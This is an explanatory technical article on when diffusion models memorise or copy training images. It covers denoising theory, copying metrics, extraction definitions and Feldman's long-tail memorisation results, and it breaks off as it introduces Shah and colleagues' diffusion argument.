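# When must a diffusion model memorise its training images? Theory and evidence

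## How diffusion models learn, and what it means for one to memorise an image

A diffusion model is a computer program that makes images or other data by removing noise. Its developers take a large collection of real pictures, add random noise to them, and train a neural network to estimate each clean picture from its noisy version. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models. The method dates from 2015 and became popular in 2020, according to *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026), a conference tutorial by Bertrand and Massias.

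Most of the pictures diffusion models make are new, but some are near-copies of training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered more than a hundred of these from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people and trademarked logos. Such copying is a problem for privacy and possibly for copyright. It also raises the theoretical question of whether better engineering could prevent copying, or whether a model must copy some images to learn well.

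Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that whether a diffusion model must memorise training images depends on how much noise it is removing. On their account, to learn as well as possible, a model must fit a training image that is the only example of a rare group when the noise is low, but not when heavy noise makes the groups hard to tell apart. Judging this argument requires understanding how diffusion models work and what is meant by "memorise", which researchers use for several different things.

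### Adding noise and taking it away

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that recurs throughout this literature, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers. Noising mixes that list with random numbers according to the formula

x_t = √(1−σ²)·x₀ + σz

Here x₀ is the clean image, z is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ, the noise level, runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The subscript t marks how far the noising has gone. The factor √(1−σ²) shrinks the image as the noise grows. This keeps the spread of the numbers constant for suitably scaled data, which is why researchers call the scheme variance-preserving. Other papers leave out the shrinking and let the noise grow without limit. The two conventions describe the same process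 on different scales, so a noise level of 0.95 here corresponds to about 3.0 in the other.

The denoiser is a function D, in practice a neural network, that takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. During training, the computer repeatedly picks a training image x₀, a noise level σ and some noise, and mixes the noise into the image at that level to get a noisy image x_t. It measures the squared error ‖D(x_t, σ) − x₀‖² and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. The training loss is this error averaged over all the training images, noise levels and noise.

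Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean, E[x₀|x_t], and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls it the optimal denoiser. When the input is very noisy, a good denoiser returns a blur because the best guess is an average of many plausible images.

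Generation runs on a related quantity, the score. If p_t is the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇log p_t(x_t). It points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Tweedie's formula connects it to the denoiser:

∇log p_t(x_t) = (√(1−σ²)·E[x₀|x_t] − x_t) / σ²

The score is a vector that points from the current noisy image towards the scaled-down estimate of the clean one, and it gets longer as the noise level falls. A network that has learnt the denoiser has therefore also learnt the score.

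To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise and moves down through a series of noise levels. Suppose it is at level σ and wants to reach a lower level σ′. It first asks the denoiser for a clean estimate D. From that it works out what the noise must have been, ẑ = (x_t − √(1−σ²)·D)/σ. Then it mixes the two again in the proportions of the lower level:

x_new = √(1−σ′²)·D + σ′·ẑ

This rearranges the deterministic update that *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) writes in terms of the score. At the last step σ′ is 0, so the noise term vanishes and the output is the denoiser's final estimate. A single step from pure noise would give only a blurred average, but with many steps each estimate can be sharper than the one before. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) got very good CIFAR-10 images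 with 35 network evaluations per image. Some samplers also add fresh noise along the way. With an exact score and fine enough steps, they draw from the same distribution of final images as the deterministic sampler.

### What a perfectly trained model would do

The developers of a model never have the true distribution of images. They have n training images x₁, …, xₙ, and the training loss is an average over those alone. At one noise level it is

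L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ N(x; √(1−σ²)·xᵢ, σ²I)·‖D(x) − xᵢ‖² dx

where N is the bell-shaped density of noisy versions of image i. Now suppose that the network could represent any function at all. Its output at each noisy image x is then a free choice, independent of its output everywhere else, and the loss can be minimised one x at a time. For a fixed x, what remains is a weighted sum of squared distances from D(x) to the training images. This sum has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

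Σᵢ N(x; √(1−σ²)·xᵢ, σ²I)·(D(x) − xᵢ) = 0

Solving for D(x) gives the empirical optimum:

D*(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·xᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √(1−σ²)·xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √(1−σ²)·xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The best possible denoiser for a finite training set therefore outputs a weighted average of the training images. Each weight is the probability that the noisy image came from that training image, given that it came from one of them. Shah and colleagues describe every training image as pulling the noisy one towards itself, with nearer images pulling harder.

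The weights become more unequal as σ falls. At high noise, all the training images are about equally likely sources, and D* returns something close to the average of the whole dataset. Karras and colleagues computed this optimum for CIFAR-10 and show its output approaching the mean image as noise increases. At low noise, the small σ² in the exponent magnifies any difference in distance. Halving σ multiplies the exponents by four (ignoring the slight change in the shrinking factor), so an image that is only modestly closer than the others soon gets almost all the weight.

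The sampler therefore copies training images, because its output is the denoiser's estimate at the last and lowest noise level. Gu and colleagues prove that as this level goes to zero, the weight on the nearest training image goes to 1 and the other weights go to 0. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the result as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. With fine enough steps, the sampler exactly reverses the noising of the training set, so over many runs it produces each training image equally often and nothing else.

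### A training set of two numbers

The smallest interesting case has "images" that are single numbers and a training set of just two, −1 and +1. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through it with the unshrunken kind of noise, and Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, with the variance-preserving kind. The empirical optimum is the weight on +1 minus the weight on −1. Writing out the two exponentials and cancelling their common factors leaves

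D*(x_t) = tanh(√(1−σ²)·x_t/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero. For a noisy value x_t = 0.3, the formula gives about 0.997 at σ = 0.3. The value almost certainly came from +1, so the denoiser returns almost exactly that training point. At σ = 0.95, the formula gives only about 0.10. The weights are then roughly 55% on +1 and 45% on −1, so the best guess lies between the two training points and is close to neither.

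But the compromise disappears during sampling. Starting from 0.3 at σ = 0.95, only three steps of the update rule give the following:

| Noise level σ | Current value | Denoiser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.9996 |
| 0 | 0.9996 | (finished) |

By symmetry, a start at −0.3 ends close to −1. With finer steps, every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1, so the model produces only its two training points, each half the time. If those points were a sample from, say, all the numbers between −1 and +1, the model would never produce the other numbers in that range.

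When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the sign of the starting value no longer determines which point the sample reaches. Raya and Ambrogioni calculate that the sample at first drifts around zero, then settles towards one of the points when the noise falls to near a critical level, which works out at σ ≈ 0.77. Noise added earlier mostly has no lasting effect, and noise added much later cannot change which point the sample reaches.

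### Four things that "memorising" can mean

The empirical optimum memorises in every ordinary sense of the word. Real models are less clear-cut, and it helps to keep four ideas apart.

A model fits a training example if its loss on that example is low, regardless of how the model achieves this. A model trained on thousands of photographs of clear skies will denoise another such photograph well, whether or not that one was also in its training set. What counts as a low loss depends on the noise level. In the two-point example at σ = 0.95, even the empirical optimum has an average squared error of about 0.9, barely better than the error of 1 from always guessing zero. At σ = 0.3, its error is below 0.01.

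Vitaly Feldman introduced label memorisation as a measure for classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "cat" to images. It is the increase in the chance that a classifier gives an example its recorded label when that example is added to the training set. Unlike fitting, it requires comparing training with and without the example. The measure has no direct equivalent for an image generator with no labels to predict, so applying Feldman's reasoning to diffusion models requires a substitute.

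Copying means generating an image that closely matches a particular training image. Fitting a training image does not guarantee that the model will copy it. A denoiser can restore a lightly noised training image very accurately and still never generate it, because the earlier, noisier steps of generation may never bring a sample close to it.

Extraction means deliberately recovering training images from a model. Nasr and colleagues define it using a distance function ℓ and a threshold δ. A training image x is extractable if some efficient procedure, working from the model without being given x, produces an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. The procedure is not given x because it could then simply return it. They call an image "eidetically memorised" if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it, which separates recovering a rare picture from recovering one that the dataset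 contains a thousand times. They also distinguish extraction from two weaker attacks: completing a picture when the attacker already has part of it, and inferring whether a given picture was in the training set.

Successful extraction proves that a model can produce a copy, but it does not show how often ordinary users will get one. A failed attempt may only mean that the attacker did not search hard enough.

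Shah and colleagues define memorisation in their theorem as small error on rare training examples, which is fitting, but in their experiments they count generated images that resemble training images, which is copying. Using evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other requires an extra step of reasoning.

### How researchers measure copying

The usual procedure is to generate thousands of images, find the nearest training image to each, and report the share that come closer than some threshold. That share depends heavily on the choice of distance measure and threshold.

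The simplest distance compares pixels. Nasr and colleagues take the square root of the average squared difference between two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. When given the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a portrait 0.031 from a training photograph, which they count as a copy. They don't count a generated portrait of Barack Obama that is recognisable but more than 0.3 from every training image. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a new but recognisable portrait could still harm someone's privacy. Pixel distance can also be small between unrelated pictures, for instance when both have a large grey background. To reduce this problem when searching Stable Diffusion's output, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles.

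Gu and colleagues instead use a relative test, which counts a generated image as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The factor of one third comes from earlier work, which found that it agreed well with human judgement. The test adapts to how closely packed the nearby training images are, but if the training set contains the same picture twice, the two distances are almost equal and the test misses even a perfect copy.

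More recent work tends to compare features, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes to summarise an image. Two pictures that differ by a slight crop or a change of brightness can have very different pixels but similar features. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use features from SSCD, a network built to detect copies. They count a generated image as a copy when its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Shah and colleagues use features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and tune three thresholds for each dataset, for possible, partial and exact copies.

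In their results, the copying rate depends heavily on the similarity threshold. After standard training on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures, 79% of generated images exceed a similarity of 0.9, and 57% still exceed 0.95. With 3,000 training pictures, 53% exceed 0.9 but only 0.08% exceed 0.95, so the second model could be described as copying half the time or almost never. Copying rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same features and threshold.

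### Why the standard quality score does not help

Marion and Wu separate two things that people want from a generator, novelty (the absence of copies) and fidelity (agreement with the true distribution of images). A model can have perfect novelty and no fidelity if it outputs random static, or high fidelity and no novelty if it replays its training set.

The standard score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, measures something close to fidelity. It passes the generated images and a set of real ones through a network called Inception, then compares the means μ and covariances C of the two sets of features:

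FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(C_g + C_r − 2(C_g C_r)^½)

The subscripts stand for generated and real, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. FID doesn't measure whether individual generated images match individual training images. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary model, "copycat", that only outputs training images. Researchers commonly compute FID on CIFAR-10 by comparing 50,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images, which gives copycat a perfect score of 0.

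Comparing against held-out test images also fails to reveal copying. When Jiralerspong and colleagues scored Copycat against the test set, it still beat the best models of the time. Marion and Wu found the same problem during actual training. As their model went from making new images to making copies, its FID against the training set and its FID against the test set stayed nearly identical. The two sets come from the same source and are close to each other, so a model's distance to one can differ from its distance to the other by no more than the small distance between the two sets.

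The old Inception network is only part of the problem. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports that FID does not track how often people mistake generated images for real ones, but that it does when DINOv2 replaces Inception. This improves the measurement of fidelity, but the test-set comparison that the copycat won already used DINOv2 features. Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a different score that penalises generated images suspiciously close to training images, though it still combines novelty and quality in a single number. When studying whether copying is necessary, it is safer to report a copying rate and a quality score side by side, because a model can improve its FID by copying more.

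### The puzzle

In classification, a network can fit every training label and still do well on new examples. Marion and Wu stress that diffusion is different, because the one denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss generates only copies of the training images. Yet the models people use were trained to reduce this loss, and they mostly generate new images.

Gu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and checked 10,000 generated pictures with the one-third test. They found no copies at any point in training. When they trained the same design of model on only 1,000 images, for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, more than 90% of the output was copies. So a real network can come close to the empirical optimum, but with more data and an ordinary training run it stays well away. This could be because the network lacks the capacity,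 because training ends too soon, or because networks favour smoother functions. Bertrand and Massias end the first part of their tutorial by asking why diffusion models generate anything new, when a properly trained one should generate only its training data.

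## Why a classifier may need to fit examples it has seen only once

The idea that good learning can require memorising comes from research on classifiers. Image classifiers typically give the recorded label to 95–100% of their training examples, even when they are right on only 50–80% of new ones. To do this, they must fit outliers and even mislabelled pictures. Standard theory treats learning as a balance between matching the data and keeping the model simple. Fitting a mislabelled picture makes the model more complicated and does not appear to improve its accuracy on new pictures.

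Feldman (2019) proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting some rare examples helps a learning algorithm with similar examples later. The algorithm cannot tell these examples apart from the worthless ones, so it has to fit both to get the benefit. Shah and colleagues later adapted this argument to diffusion models. In this section, "memorisation" means label memorisation, except in the last part, which concerns the information a model retains about whole examples.

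### Why a single example is ambiguous

Feldman treats each class of images as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species, whether close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few combinations of species and view are common, and many are rare. In image collections annotated in enough detail to count subpopulations, the frequencies follow this long-tailed pattern.

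Suppose a training set has n examples and one of them is a singleton, the only example from its subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all the data, fitting the singleton should help the classifier with the subpopulation's other members and so lower its overall error by something like 1/n. The gain from one singleton is tiny, but a large training set can contain thousands of them. If the subpopulation's frequency is closer to 1/n², another member will almost certainly never appear, and fitting the singleton gains next to nothing.

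In both cases the training set contains only one example, so an algorithm cannot tell the cases apart by counting. If it does not fit any example it has seen only once, because some are worthless, it also loses the valuable ones.

### The price of a misfit

To calculate the loss, Feldman begins with a simplified problem. There are N possible items, and no item resembles any other. Each item stands for a whole subpopulation and can appear in the data many times. The algorithm is not given the frequency of any particular item, but at most a list of possible frequencies, π. Each item's frequency is drawn at random from π, and all the frequencies are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The labels are drawn at random separately, so an item's label gives no information about its frequency. The algorithm receives n labelled examples and must then label a new one from the same source.

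If an item has frequency α, the probability that it appears at one given place in the training set and nowhere else is α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. Bayes's rule says to weight each possible frequency by this probability. The expected frequency of an item that appeared exactly once is then

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E averages over the frequencies that an item can have. The numerator has one more factor of α because α is the quantity whose average we want. The same reasoning gives a value τ_ℓ for items that appeared ℓ times, with α^(ℓ+1)(1−α)^(n−ℓ) on top and α^ℓ(1−α)^(n−ℓ) below.

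The expected frequency of an item is also the chance that the next test example will be that item. So τ₁ is the expected increase in error from getting one singleton wrong. Feldman's main theorem (Theorem 2.3) adds up these costs. For every learning algorithm A and every training set Z,

error(A | Z) ≥ opt(Z) + Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ · m_ℓ

Here m_ℓ is the expected number of distinct items that A mislabels among those that appear ℓ times in Z. opt(Z) is the lowest expected error any algorithm could achieve after training on Z.

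The proof splits the error between items in the training set and items outside it. Since labels and frequencies are independent, each mislabelled training item adds exactly its expected frequency, τ_ℓ, to the error. For an item outside the training set, predicting the most probable label given the data minimises the expected error. The best algorithm therefore fits every training example and predicts the most probable label for every other item, which does not require knowing π.

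The theorem compares A with the best possible algorithm for the same training set, not with a perfect classifier. Even the best algorithm has a large error on long-tailed data, because many subpopulations never appear in training. The sum in the formula measures only the additional error from failing to fit training examples.

### A worked example

One of Feldman's examples has two kinds of subpopulation. With n = 10,000 training examples, n/2 = 5,000 subpopulations have frequency 1/n and n²/2 = 50 million have frequency 1/n². The expected counts are as follows.

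| | Frequency 1/n | Frequency 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 5,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Subpopulations with exactly one training example | about 1,840 | about 5,000 |
| Subpopulations with exactly two | about 920 | about 0.25 |

Each of the more frequent subpopulations has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of appearing exactly once. The very rare ones almost never appear twice, so nearly all of their 5,000 or so training examples are singletons. A given singleton therefore has a 1,840/6,840, or 27%, chance of coming from a subpopulation that matters. Its expected frequency is

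τ₁ ≈ 0.27 × (1/n) + 0.73 × (1/n²) ≈ 0.27/n

An algorithm that mislabels 5,000 singletons, half the training set, has an error about 5,000 × 0.27/10,000 ≈ 13 percentage points above the best possible. If the algorithm knew the true frequencies, it could ignore all 5,000 of the very rare singletons and lose at most 0.005 percentage points. It needs to fit the very rare singletons only because it doesn't know which ones they are.

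If a subpopulation appears twice, it is almost certainly one of the more frequent ones. About 920 of the more frequent subpopulations appear exactly twice, whereas the expected number of very rare ones that do so is only 0.25.

Feldman uses the same example to show why conventional guarantees are a poor guide here. A guarantee that ignores the likely frequencies must hold even if fitting singletons brings no benefit, so an algorithm based on it would fit none of them.

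### When the price is large and when it is negligible

A long list of rare subpopulations is not enough to make fitting necessary. What counts is how much of the data belongs to subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows (Lemma 2.6) that, for large n and N,

τ₁ ≥ (1/5n) × (share of the data with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n)

In the worked example that share is one half, so the lemma guarantees that τ₁ is at least 0.1/n. The actual value is 0.27/n. The bound is lower because the lemma's constants are loose, but the lemma is meant to show what mainly determines τ₁, not to estimate it closely.

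A companion result (Lemma 2.7) shows that τ₁ is at most 2θ if no subpopulation has a frequency between some very small value θ and t/n, where t is a moderately large number that depends on θ and on the share of data below θ. We can change the worked example to have such a gap, with half the data coming from subpopulations with frequencies of at most 1/(2n²) and the other half from subpopulations with at least 22 expected training examples each. About half the training set would still be singletons, but practically all of them would come from the very rare subpopulations. Misfitting them all would raise the error by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points.

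Real frequencies seldom have such a gap. A common model for them is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most frequent item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. For N = 50,000 items and n = 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest item has a frequency of about 0.09/n, so an average singleton matters about five times as much as it would in the worst case.

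About 17% of the training examples in this setting are singletons. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that can only guess on singletons gets 90% of them wrong. Its excess error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the excess error is about 4 points, on top of an unavoidable 8.5%.

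### From fitting to memorising

So far the argument concerns fitting, not label memorisation. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

The classifier h is random because training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Suppose a network trained without a certain picture would label it correctly 95% of the time, and adding the picture to the training set raises this to 100%. The network fits the picture, but the picture's memorisation score is only 0.05. If the network trained without the picture could only guess among ten classes, the same perfect fit would give a score of 0.9.

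It follows from the definition that an algorithm's chance of misclassifying an example it trained on equals its chance of misclassifying that example without having trained on it, minus the memorisation score. Fitting an example therefore requires memorising it only when the algorithm cannot predict its label from the other data. This can be because the label is unpredictable or because no feasible computation can find the pattern. An example with many close relatives in the training set can have a score near zero, because the algorithm can predict its label from them. A singleton is more likely to need memorising, but its label may still be predictable if neighbouring subpopulations share it.

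The average memorisation score over a training set equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, apart from the usually negligible effect of training on one fewer example. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24.

The argument also applies when labels may be wrong. If a singleton's recorded label might be wrong but is still more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is still the best choice. Failing to fit it then increases the expected error by τ₁ times the difference between the probabilities of the recorded label and the next most likely one. When a mislabelled example has many similar examples with correct labels, fitting it is unnecessary and can do harm.

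Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in their survey, *SoK*, that the definition can also cover generative models if one replaces label accuracy with a performance measure that needs no label.

### Who pays when memorising is limited

If memorising helps accuracy, preventing it should reduce accuracy. The best-known way to limit memorisation is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing any one training example will barely alter the probability of any output. Smaller values of its parameter ε give more privacy. Feldman proves that even a weak version, which protects only the labels, restricts how well an algorithm can fit unpredictable singletons. With ten equally likely labels and ε = ln 6, the algorithm can label such a singleton correctly at most 60% of the time.

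Feldman then calculates the resulting loss for Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combined 50,000 examples of a majority with 10,000 of a minority, and each group had its own 5,000 subpopulations, the same privacy guarantee would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the minority as for the majority. A group as large as the majority but with more varied members would also lose about twice as much accuracy as the majority.

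Feldman cites experiments that agree with this prediction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, and Hooker and colleagues found that compressing networks reduced accuracy unevenly. Earlier, Papernot and colleagues used private training to reach 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. Better methods may close some of that gap, but Feldman claims that long-tailed data make part of it permanent.

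### Why continuous data need a further assumption

In the simplified problem, the same item can appear in both training and testing, but real photographs almost never recur pixel for pixel. Any good classifier could be modified to give a wrong answer on each exact training image and its usual answer everywhere else. It would then misfit the entire training set, but its error on new images would barely change. A bad classifier could likewise be modified to fit every training image while remaining bad on new ones. Without some link between a training image and similar images, fitting the training set has no bearing on accuracy on new images.

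Feldman supplies the link with an assumption called coupling. The data are now a mixture of N subpopulations that do not overlap, and every member of a subpopulation has the same label. Take a training example x whose subpopulation has ℓ training examples, and let x′ be a random new member of that subpopulation. An algorithm is coupled with strength λ_ℓ if

TV(prediction on x, prediction on x′) ≤ 1 − λ_ℓ

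TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions fall in any given set of labels. At λ_ℓ = 1 the predictions have identical distributions, so an algorithm that always mislabels x always mislabels its relatives too. At λ_ℓ = 0 the condition is empty. The earlier theorem then carries over with each cost multiplied by the strength of the coupling (Theorem 3.2):

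error(A) ≥ opt + E[Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ · τ_ℓ · m_ℓ]

In the worked example, a coupling strength of one half would lower the guaranteed loss from 13 points to less than 7. The classifier with a list of exceptions has almost no coupling, so the theorem correctly predicts no loss from the examples it fails to fit.

Whether an algorithm is coupled depends on how it works and on the geometry of the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image, has full coupling if every subpopulation is a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when different subpopulations point in nearly independent directions. The example of this case uses roughly n² dimensions for n training examples. For 50,000 examples, that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, far more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

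No such proof exists for deep networks. Feldman argues by analogy that their final layers behave partly like nearest-neighbour rules and partly like linear classifiers, so they probably have some coupling too. This is plausible for a network that has learnt useful features, but the strength of the coupling has to be measured experimentally.

### Testing the theory on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the predicted effects in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Measuring memorisation directly means retraining many times without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other two collections, giving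 each network a random 70% of the data. They estimated each example's memorisation score by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They also used the same networks to estimate how much each training example influenced accuracy on each test example.

Memorisation was common in the photographs. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had scores of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts. Removing the high-scoring ImageNet examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%. The memorised examples were therefore modestly more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

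A more specific prediction is that memorising a training example should help the model classify particular test examples from the same subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
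|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test examples involved | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples that depend on only one training example | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The low numbers for MNIST are expected because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. In the other two datasets, most of the affected test examples depended strongly on a single training example, as the theory requires.

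They then retrained the CIFAR-100 network without the training examples in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 888 test examples in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The removed examples had therefore helped the network almost only on a few test examples similar to them.

Some of those relatives are closer than the theory is meant to cover. When the influence was above 40 percentage points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. CIFAR-100 is known to contain such duplicates. More than 80% of the influences were below that threshold, and those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same series. Duplicates therefore inflate the result but do not explain all of it.

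The experiments are good evidence that training on rare examples helps a network classify similar ones, which supports coupling in real networks. They are weaker evidence that the network needs to fit the rare examples. Removing an example takes away everything the network could have learnt from it, whereas the theory concerns an algorithm that trains on the example and still gets its label wrong. A direct test would keep the rare examples in the training set and stop the network from fitting them.

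Arpit and colleagues had come closer to such an experiment in 2017. They used regularisation, which discourages complicated models, to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and found that accuracy with the true labels hardly fell. They concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their true training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising many labels. Two techniques did reduce the fit to the true labels, to about 97%. With these, unlike the others, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

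Memorising an example may also help a model make predictions for inputs that do not closely resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model whose inputs combine several features, some of which appear only once in training. They prove that the model can learn many of these rare features well enough to predict correctly when a new input combines them for the first time. They also trained networks to add the values of three pictured symbols, including some from classes that appeared exactly once. Networks that processed each symbol separately and memorised the training data could handle new combinations of these symbols. Networks did much worse if strong regularisation prevented memorisation or if they processed all three pictures together.

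### Remembering more than the label

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show that for some problems an accurate classifier cannot store only a picture's label, which is a small piece of information, and forget nearly everything else about the picture. They measure memorisation by the mutual information between the model and its training set, which is the number of bits the model reveals about the training data to somebody who already knows the true distribution exactly. This measure leaves out useful general knowledge and counts only the accidental details of particular examples.

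In one of their problems, each example is a string of d bits, and its label names its subpopulation. Each subpopulation has fixed values for a small random subset of the bits, and the rest are uniformly random. An algorithm with only one example from a subpopulation cannot determine which bits are fixed and therefore which to keep.

Their experiments used 1,000-bit examples from 500 equally common subpopulations, each with about 170 fixed bits. Two examples from the same subpopulation agree on those 170 bits and on about half of the other 830, or about 585 in total. Two from different subpopulations agree on about 500, give or take 16. The gap of 85 is easy to detect, so one stored example is enough to recognise others from its subpopulation. But if the model kept only 100 bits of that example, the expected agreement would be 58.5 against 50, give or take 5. With hundreds of subpopulations,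 many wrong ones would match just as well by chance.

Brown and colleagues prove that for such problems any algorithm with close to the lowest possible error must retain a number of bits proportional to nd, the size of the entire training set. Most of that information is irrelevant to the task. They also trained simple classifiers on this synthetic data and tried to reconstruct the singletons by searching for the inputs that each classifier most confidently assigned to a given label. On average they recovered over 97% of the bits. The theorem does not guarantee that such an attack will work on other models, because a model can contain information in a form that is hard to read.

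The proof relies on singletons, which are training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. When there are as many training examples as equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the examples are singletons. Doubling the training set reduces their number, and with enough data they disappear. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens for amounts of data between these extremes. Their basic task is to decide whether a new example belongs to a given cluster, after training on k examples from it.

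Their method starts from the fact that the model can know about a new example X only through the training set S. Processing data cannot create information, so the model M contains no more information about X than about S. When X and S are only weakly related, a stronger inequality holds:

I(M; X) ≤ ρ · I(M; S)

where I is mutual information and ρ is a number below 1. To classify X well, the model needs at least some fixed amount of information about it. Dividing by ρ shows that the model must hold much more information about S. Feldman and colleagues then subtract whatever part of this describes the cluster in general, which leaves the accidental details.

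The number of bits a model must retain falls as it sees more examples, at a rate that depends on the data. For clusters with a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, and with the chosen degree of similarity between examples, ρ is roughly k/d, so the model must retain on the order of d/k bits. Averaging k examples cancels some of their random variation, so each coordinate of the average gives more information about the cluster and the model needs fewer coordinates. For the fixed-bit problem of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, as d/4ᵏ. A bit that varies between examples cannot be one of the fixed ones, so each additional example rules out many irrelevant bits. Going from one example to five divides the requirement by 5 for bell-shaped clusters and by 256 for the fixed-bit problem. Simple algorithms come close to both limits over a range of small k.

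In a mixture of many clusters, the requirements add up, and clusters with few training examples contribute the most each. The need to memorise can persist after singletons disappear. Suppose there are K equally common clusters and the training set grows from K examples to K log K. Hardly any singletons remain, so the argument of Brown and colleagues no longer gives a useful bound, but each bell-shaped cluster now has around log K examples and still requires about d/log K bits. A few related training examples can immediately remove the need to memorise a label, because they reveal it, but the need to retain details of the examples themselves can fade much more slowly.

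## The case for fitting rare images when little noise is added

Shah and colleagues released their adaptation of Feldman's argument in February 2025, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, and revised it in March 2026. They keep Feldman's mixture of subpopulations with unknown frequencies but replace classification error with a denoising loss. Their theorems concern fitting, but in this section a model memorises an image only if training on that image caused the model's low loss on it.

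### From labels to denoising

Shah and colleagues fix a single noise level σ and consider only the denoiser h that the learning algorithm produces for that level. Real networks use one set of weights for all noise levels, but treating each level separately allows the conclusions to differ between low and high noise.

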